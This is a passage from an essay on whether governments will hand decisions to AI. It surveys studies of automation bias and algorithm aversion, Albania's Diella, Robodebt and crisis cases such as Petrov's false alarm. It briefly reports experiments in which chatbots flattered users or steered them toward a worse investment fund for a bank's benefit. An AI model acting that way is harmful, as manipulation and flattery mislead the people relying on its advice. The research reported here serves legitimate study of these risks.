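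Vaintrob would rather have agencies start early and build up gradually, by hiring technical staff, simplifying the purchase of systems that have passed tests, and choosing simple safeguards, since officials will drop very burdensome ones first in a crisis. This seems the better course for the cabinet, provided it also keeps its own analysts. Without them, gradual adoption could lead to the dependence that the drift view predicts, and Vaintrob acknowledges that steady adoption might make officials less alert to the risks.

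### What the gains of 2026 settle

The figures from METR and OpenAI show that AI improved very quickly in 2026. It was therefore wrong to expect a stall in AI to give governments plenty of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They also said that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better ones. That looks overconfident given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up development at Anthropic. In a note to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved.

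No AI breakthrough could count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, so it needs another test. They propose watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks, and by that measure their view is holding up fairly well. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) found that adoption had accelerated, but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use, even though three administrations in a row had made adoption a priority. But such inventories mostly record official projects and can't show how often a senior official follows a chatbot's advice, so they are much better evidence about formal delegation than about de facto reliance.

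The rapid gains in AI also mean that governments can achieve less by adapting slowly, because the technology may be replaced before they finish. A factory owner who took twenty years to reorganise around electric motors was still using them at the end, but a legislature that spends four years writing careful rules for an AI adviser may find that the system is no longer in use.

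## Do people defer to machine advice when the stakes are high?

Slow procurement and careful laws can keep machines from gaining formal power, but they protect people's say only if ministers sometimes refuse to sign what the machine recommends. Supporters of the drift view assume that ministers seldom will. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions for decades and found that people sometimes follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) and sometimes reject it despite evidence in its favour (algorithm aversion). Automation bias might lead a cabinet to black out the north on a false alarm, and algorithm aversion might lead it to leave the grid running while the attackers wrecked it.

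### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In most of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do from details in their applications. They then chose whether to bet on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which was more accurate but far from perfect. In the first experiment, well over half of the people who hadn't seen how the model performed bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less willing to bet on it, even when their own mistakes had been worse.

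In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after seeing another estimate. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some people thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. A minister who expected 100 deaths and moved 45% of the way towards a machine's estimate of 300 would settle on 190.

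The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may well start out trusting a machine and lose that trust when they see it fail. Logg and colleagues also tested US national security professionals, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did and were less accurate as a result.

### Officials, cadets and judges

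Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in two experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants. Participants made decisions about teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In both experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they believed it came from an algorithm or an expert.

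Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. But the test took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm. Officials elsewhere might be less wary. People who defer to machines and experts equally may also still defer a great deal, so a cabinet could come to rely on a machine without trusting it any more than it used to trust its engineers.

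*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. This suggests that officers can reject a faulty system's advice, but may also reject sound advice that conflicts with their prejudices.

Military identification is closer to the cabinet's work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in seven or ten seconds. Most then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the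 most. People apparently become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then more careful as they learn more.

Switching answers isn't always a mistake, though, because much of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by following the machine.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly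 twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, but this made little difference to the civilians. The researchers think military education explains these results but say they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier.

The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians', far more than automation bias. These figures probably overstate the aversion, because the number of rounds suggests that they include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Still, rejecting good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

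Some of the best evidence from real official work comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. In nearly 60% of their prompts, judges asked for information about the law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, they handed over much of the judgment itself, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance.

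The specific training led judges to use the assistant more for limited tasks, such as improving a text, and less for open legal questions, where it was more likely to invent an answer. Courts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals didn't rise. That is fairly reassuring, but appeals in Pakistan often take years. Mehmood and colleagues also didn't plant errors in the assistant's answers, so the study doesn't show how many the judges would have caught.

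### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in the AI's answers. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. Using a calculator is different, because the user hands over one step and still judges the result. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people, although the participants were solving puzzles rather than making management decisions.

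Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

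Shaw and Nave then tested a 30-second limit on 485 people. Another test, with 450 other people, combined immediate feedback with 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
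| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% |

The 80% is weaker support for the drift view than it looks, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and many of those people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32%, or 14 points, is a better measure of the damage. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points. On those figures, people would do better on average with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. That average should not reassure a cabinet much if a single wrong answer could destroy its transformers.

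People also follow advice from machines that serve someone else's interests. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Chatbots were just as persuasive when participants learned that they came from a bank with an interest in the choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less influence. Requiring AI suppliers to declare their interests might therefore do little to protect a cabinet.

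A flattering machine might do more than confirm what ministers already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, reports an experiment on ordinary users, with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. On average, AI advice moved people away from their first inclination, even though the AI flattered them and offered more arguments for their side. Most experts surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had predicted that the advice would confirm what users already thought.

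### When deference is reasonable

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and a minister can't tell which answers are wrong. If the minister overrules a tenth of the answers at random, accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. A minister in this position who never overrules the machine is behaving sensibly.

Overruling improves accuracy only if more than half the overruled answers are wrong. Because the machine gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, the minister has to be more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. The ministers who caught half of a machine's mistakes and overruled 4% of its correct answers were only 12.5 times as likely, so their review lowered accuracy. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, they would need to be more than 99 times as likely.

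Even an expert should often defer to a more accurate machine. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, an engineer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 23 of every 100 questions, and the machine will be right on 19 of those and the engineer on four.

A machine's overall record can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose a system misread 10 of 900 routine intrusions and 40 of 100 unusual ones. It was right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the unusual intrusions, so an engineer who is right on 80% of those is a better guide to them. An attack serious enough to reach the cabinet will probably be unusual, so ministers need to know how the system has done on similar attacks.

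### Why the results differ

Expertise helps people who can check the advice, as the cadets could by looking at the aircraft. But expertise can also make people overconfident, as it seems to have done with Logg's security professionals. Ministers are seldom experts in power grids, and they may know about as much about AI as the group Horowitz and Kahn found most easily swayed.

People also trust a machine less when they can see its errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the model make mistakes, and Shaw and Nave told participants at once when they had followed bad advice. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with machines that were consistently accurate than with ones whose accuracy varied. This supports the drift view, because it suggests people will check machines less as the machines improve. In government, some errors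 may never become visible. If the cabinet shuts down the north and the attack stops, nobody can be sure whether it would have stopped anyway.

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed a chatbot's wrong advice, but it made them worse at finding the right answer when they rejected that advice. When the chatbot was wrong, people with a time limit rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time. A minister in a hurry may therefore reject a machine's bad advice and choose something just as bad.

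Much also depends on who will be blamed. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in a complex automated system may similarly become a "moral crumple zone", taking most of the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. The minister who signs the shutdown has little control over how the machine analyses the network, but the signature draws blame away from the company that built the machine and the officials who designed the procedure.

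Fear of blame can push a minister to follow the machine or to overrule it. Suppose wrongly overruling it would damage her career three times as much as wrongly following it. If she cares only about her career, she will overrule the machine only when she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong, even if both mistakes would do the country equal harm. The Dutch civil servants had just seen a government fall after officials put too much faith in a system, which may have made following one seem riskier. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If the machine acts unless ministers object, letting it go ahead may feel like inaction, which gives them another reason not to veto it.

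### What helps people disagree

Explanations, the most obvious remedy, have a poor record. Selten and colleagues found that explanations did not change police officers' trust in AI recommendations. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, while designs that make people check the advice themselves work better.

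Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs in 2021. About 200 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a busy cabinet might well switch them off.

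Deciding first may also partly explain why people deferred so much less in the aircraft studies than on the Wharton puzzles. Everyone in the aircraft studies answered before seeing the machine's advice, while the Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before thinking. But the tasks are too different for the gap to show how much deciding first helps. A first answer can also make people stubborn, and it is independent of the machine only if they have other information. Ministers could write down their decision before opening the machine's recommendation, but if their only map of the attack also came from the machine, it would already have influenced that decision.

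Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, the largest improvement in the Wharton experiments. Ministers could get similar feedback in exercises, where the organisers know the answer and can reveal it immediately.

### From the laboratory to the cabinet

None of these experiments tested a government cabinet, and most involved very small stakes. The Wharton participants could earn 20 cents for a right answer, and the cadets got a tiny amount of course credit just for finishing. Real danger might make people more careful, but not necessarily. In an experiment at Volvo described in The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

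Most participants also worked alone on questions with a correct answer. Ministers can question one another and call in outside experts, and they often have days to decide. This could make them better at catching errors, or each could assume that somebody else had checked. They also argue about goals, where experimenters have no correct answer to score them against. A minister may reject advice for political reasons unrelated to trust in the machine.

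People can also rely on a machine too much by failing to act because it gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test these errors of omission. A cabinet that never hears about an intrusion, for example, has no advice to overrule. They add that an organisation can order its staff to trust a system more than is warranted, and the staff would then follow bad advice even if they had no bias themselves.

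Evidence from outside the laboratory is still thin. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that most studies of how people use chatbots for consequential choices record what people intend or report, not what they do. Ministers are especially hard to observe. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* cites a Lithuanian investigation as evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas. But when AlgorithmWatch asked about one digital minister, his ministry replied that he doesn't use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister". If a minister does use a chatbot to organise a problem, counting how often the minister overrides its advice would miss the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

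## What have governments handed to machines so far, and would citizens accept more?

Researchers can't observe a cabinet as closely as Shaw and Nave observed people solving puzzles. But governments announce some of the tasks they give to machines, and reporters, prosecutors and judges sometimes find out what happened next. In the boldest announcement, Albania added an AI system to its cabinet in September 2025 to award state contracts. More than a year later, the system had apparently not awarded any. Elsewhere, politicians have used machines in real decisions without announcing it.

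### Albania's minister for tenders

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get official documents. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and digitally stamped 36,000 documents, according to a government web page reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. On 11 September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award every tender in which the government hires private companies, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025).

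Officials can take bribes or favour their relatives, and Rama argued that a machine would give them fewer chances to do either. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a law firm's summary, quotes his promise that procurement would be "100 percent free of corruption". Choosing a contractor is a smaller decision than passing a budget, because the government has already decided what to build. But it still spends public money, and Rama proposed letting a machine decide without review, which is the last step of delegation.

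The legal documents were much more modest. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and they gave Diella no powers of its own. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama had to use his own speaking time when the avatar addressed parliament, because the decree had made the avatar his responsibility.

A year after the appointment, reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said it was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama had said in March that the reform should be finished by 2027, as NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports. In a speech covered by Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he said experts had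 written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and the government was now ready to start building the system. Since the system had not been built, Diella is very unlikely to have been using it to award tenders.

Diella has done a lot of clerical work. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* puts its total as of November 2026 at more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. If both counts start from the launch, its monthly average rose from about 4,500 documents before it became a minister to nearly 9,000 afterwards.

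The plan for tenders has also become less ambitious. In November Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. He added that anyone with doubts could check the whole process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will now analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a virtual file on each business. These tasks amount to informing and perhaps recommending, the two lowest steps. They could still influence many awards, because an official who picks a bidder that the machine has marked as risky will have to justify the choice if the work is late.

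Two other Albanian projects have had less attention. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) reports that the government has used AI to translate Albanian legislation and align it with EU law. This is closer to lawmaking than anything Diella has done. The government also plans to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants by the end of 2026, to take notes, brief them on what they missed and suggest responses in debates. The governing Socialists hold 83 of the 140 seats. If the assistants go only to them, AI would strengthen the majority against the opposition that is supposed to check it.

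### The agency behind the avatar

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. Prosecutors accuse its former director and her deputy of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, a bne IntelliNews summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes and that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. 24 Orë's fuller account, *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, reports that men with a police siren abducted a technology entrepreneur in August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion to minister. They put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his complaints about more than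 a dozen of the agency's tenders.

The contract to develop Diella isn't among the tenders under suspicion, and no court had convicted anyone when OCCRP published its findings. In November 2026 the former director was still under orders to report to the special prosecutors.

Using a machine to score bids might not have stopped this scheme. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that, according to prosecutors, officials set unlawful criteria to favour certain companies. A machine that applied those criteria correctly would have chosen the same companies. It also can't score bids from companies that have been frightened out of bidding.

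Robin Hanson's worry about pressure on the makers of powerful AI applies to procurement too, because a small change in how bids are scored can decide who wins. Suppose one company's bid scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and another's scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total and quality for 40%, the first company wins by 78 points to 76. If each counts for half, the second wins by 77.5 to 75. Bribing the engineer in charge of the weights could tilt every contract in the country, rather than just the one gained by bribing a tender official.

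It's too early to say whether Diella has reduced corruption. A January 2026 New York Times article by Lara Jakes, reposted as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, concluded that nobody could measure its effect. Diella wasn't awarding tenders, so it had little effect.

Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who sued the government in February 2026. She said her contract allowed the government to use them for the assistant on e-Albania, but nobody had asked her about a minister. A government spokesperson called the lawsuit "meaningless", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Bisha asked for €1 million in damages and for the court to suspend the avatar until the case was decided. On 23 February a court in Tirana refused the suspension. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan,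 Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* reports that the ruling covers only the period before the main case is decided, but NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the judge also rejected the claim for damages.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers brought the bigger legal challenge, asking Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

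The court considered three grounds for hearing the case. It can strike down general rules, but these provisions were addressed to one person, Rama. It can settle disputes between state bodies about their powers, but the lawmakers hadn't shown that anybody had taken any of their powers. It can also check whether an office-holder is eligible, but Diella held no office. So the opposition lost partly because the court agreed that software isn't a minister. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court never confirmed that the appointment was constitutional.

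The court did state a principle that applies well beyond Albania's avatar, which is that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers", in the words of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The full reasoning, which the court published on 9 November, adds that whoever holds a legal power remains answerable for anything they do through an AI system, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The judges also want a clear legal framework with human oversight. Two judges dissented and would have heard the case, because a minister has to be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility. They didn't accept that presenting Diella as a minister was only a matter of image.

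The principle is a strong barrier to a formal handover in Albania, but it does much less to prevent de facto reliance. Suppose an official has to sign every award, and the new system ranks 400 bids a month. If she works 160 hours a month, she has 24 minutes for each bid. If she signs whatever the machine ranks first, nobody has formally transferred any power, and she still answers for the result. She could easily become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish describes.

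### Machines that advise rulers

The United Arab Emirates has announced a larger role for AI in lawmaking than Albania has. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to draft laws, track their effects through court rulings and public services, and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected this to cut the time needed to make a law by 70%. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the newspaper that the Emirates seemed to want to turn AI into a sort of co-legislator.

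In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, in January 2026. It was to analyse decisions as ministers made them and give technical advice. An adviser has no vote, so this role too belongs on the lower steps. Because the cabinet meets in private, outsiders can't tell whether ministers follow the system's advice or even read it.

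The Emirati plan is a harder case for the slow-change view than Albania's. Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect comes from people who can object, such as legislators, courts and voters. The Emirates' Federal National Council can discuss a bill but can't block it. Without that check, a government can probably remove more of the delay, and with it more of the chances to notice a mistake.

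Other politicians have used AI without any plan. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI services, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, for a second opinion. He would ask them what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesperson said he didn't enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT".

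Prime ministers also take advice from friends and speechwriters nobody elected, and asking a chatbot for the opposite view is a fairly healthy way to use it. But the public can rarely check what a leader asks. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question matters more, because explaining slow adoption was part of his ministry's work, and a minister who takes the explanation from a chatbot may also take from it the list of possible remedies.

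In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed a law written by ChatGPT. The councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text without telling his colleagues where it came from, and revealed its origin after the law took effect. The bill seems to have been harmless. Although the councillors didn't know its source, they could have rejected it, so this was advice rather than rule by machine.

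### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is the best-documented example of what can go wrong, though it involved no AI in the modern sense. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had yearly figures. The program spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

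Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit should have fallen by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would be billed for A$6,500 that she didn't owe.

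Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the person who got the letter had to prove the program wrong, often with payslips that were several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. This was the third step of delegation, where the machine acts unless somebody objects, but it was now up to some of the country's poorest people, not officials, to object. Here too, silence counted as consent, though many of them were ill or had moved house.

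In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. In September 2025, years after the scheme ended, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

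The program did what its designers intended, so better alignment wouldn't have helped. Ministers and senior officials chose a bad rule and kept it after people complained. Automation let them apply it hundreds of thousands of times with hardly any staff who might have noticed that the sums were wrong. This gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' point that officials with discretion can soften a bad law. It also counts against the idea that danger comes mainly from very capable machines, since a spreadsheet could have done this calculation.

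| Case | Role the government announced | Role in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Albania: Diella | Decides all tenders | Helps citizens get documents |
| Emirates: National AI System | Advises the cabinet | Not visible from outside |
| Sweden: prime minister's chatbots | None | Gives second opinions |
| Porto Alegre: water meter law | None | Drafted the text |
| Australia: Robodebt | Checks for overpayments | Claimed debts unless the citizen disproved them |

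Counting announcements would put Albania far ahead of the others. By effect on people's lives, the order is almost the reverse.

### What people say when a pollster asks

The most quoted evidence that citizens would accept more comes from IE University in Spain. In 2021 its Center for the Governance of Change asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the freed seats to an AI that would have access to people's data. In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

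With about 250 people per country, each national figure could be off by around six points by chance, which is too little to explain the gap between Spain and Britain. The wording is a bigger problem. It combined a popular idea, having fewer politicians, with a strange one, and someone who only wanted a smaller parliament might have said yes to both. Two years earlier, the same centre had asked Europeans whether an AI should make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter were in favour. Both surveys were also done before ChatGPT existed, when most people had never had a real conversation with an AI system.

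The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic consult the public, runs a more recent series of surveys called Global Dialogues. Each round asks about 1,000 people from some 70 countries about AI. In the 2025 rounds, participants tended to trust the chatbots they used more than their elected representatives or the companies that make the chatbots. They joined online, so people who like technology are probably overrepresented, and many countries had only a handful of participants. People who trust a chatbot to help them write a letter also may not trust it to set a government's budget.

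Americans are wary of AI in general. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. The question was about AI's pace rather than its use in government, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still be glad to have it process tax returns. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that most Americans wanted AI to play some part in searching for fraud in benefit claims. The Australian government thought it was doing that with Robodebt, so support for a task in general is weak evidence that people would accept the way a government carries it out.

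Answering a pollster also commits people to nothing. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to vote in Parliament according to the results of an AI system's consultations with local people. He got 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total. Unknown independents usually do badly in Britain, but very few voters took this real chance to give a machine influence over a seat in Parliament.

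### Distrusting both

In a Pew survey of September 2025, only 17% of Americans said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. But people who distrust politicians won't necessarily trust machines.

Suppose a voter rates her trust in politicians at 2 out of 10, in her chatbot at 4, and in the company that makes it at 1, and wouldn't let anyone she rated below 7 govern her. She would tell a pollster that she trusts the chatbot more than her representatives but doesn't think AI should govern, and she may well add that it is developing too fast. These answers are consistent, but a headline about only the first would make her sound as if she wanted to hand government over to AI.

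She also has to trust the people behind the chatbot. If the company trains a governing AI and the cabinet writes its instructions, she can hardly trust the whole arrangement more than the part she trusts least. "People who don't like the prime minister now hate me too," Anila Bisha said after Rama told an audience in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Albanians who suspected Rama of tolerating corruption had no reason to think better of a minister he described like that.

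Distrust of politicians could therefore push public opinion either way. It would probably raise support for a machine that people saw as independent of the government and lower support for one they saw as its mouthpiece. Supporters of the handover view need a machine that people see as independent, but governments have so far mostly offered the other kind. The polls also leave out the case those supporters care about, a machine that has earned trust over years of good work. Today's opposition to AI government is thus weak evidence about how people would vote on Claude 10. But because of that opposition, a government that went ahead now could not claim its citizens' consent, which was the handover side's best answer to Estlund.

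The slow-change view fits the evidence on formal powers. Rama wanted to give a machine one specific power, and he controlled the government and had a majority in parliament, yet after more than a year his officials were still preparing to build the system. Robodebt fits the view less well. A simple program reached hundreds of thousands of people long before the courts intervened, so slow institutions held up the remedy more than the program itself.

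Kristersson's second opinions and Rosário's bill are what we would expect to see early on if the drift view is right. Both men started using a chatbot because it was convenient, and neither needed permission. But drift is supposed to end in dependence, and neither case is close to that. Kristersson can still call his advisers, and Porto Alegre's councillors can still write a law about water meters themselves. To look for signs of dependence, a government could count its advisers and legal drafters now and check whether they are still there in ten years.

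## Does the speed of events push people out of crisis decisions?

A prime minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion usually has time to think about the answer. The rivalry view is mostly about decisions that must be made quickly because an opponent sets the pace. Nuclear-armed states have faced such decisions since the late 1950s, when long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to about half an hour. If time pressure alone forced people out of decisions, it should have forced them out of nuclear decisions first.

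### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new network of early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to confer and give orders, so Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, never picked anything up. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

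The Soviet military relied on a machine to detect missiles but left people to judge whether its warnings were real. Petrov didn't control any missiles, and the officers above him might have doubted the warning too, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war. But he used knowledge that the system didn't use. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the detection network because it had only recently gone into service.

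The odds favored his judgment that the alarm was false. If satellites raise one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once a century, 100 of every 101 warnings are false. If half of false alarms but only one in fifty real attacks would show so few missiles, the odds that this warning was false rise from 100:1 to 2,500:1. A computer could do the same calculation if its designers had thought of it beforehand. The result also depends on the political situation at the time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month earlier, killing 269 people, and a more nervous officer might have thought an attack far more likely.

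No agreement between the superpowers limited how either handled such warnings. They had promised in 1971 to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, but Petrov had only a few minutes, which left little time for a telephone call.

### What Perimeter automated

In January 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system often known as Dead Hand. Its planners feared a strike that would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, and they believed new American missiles in West Germany could reach the Moscow area in under ten minutes.

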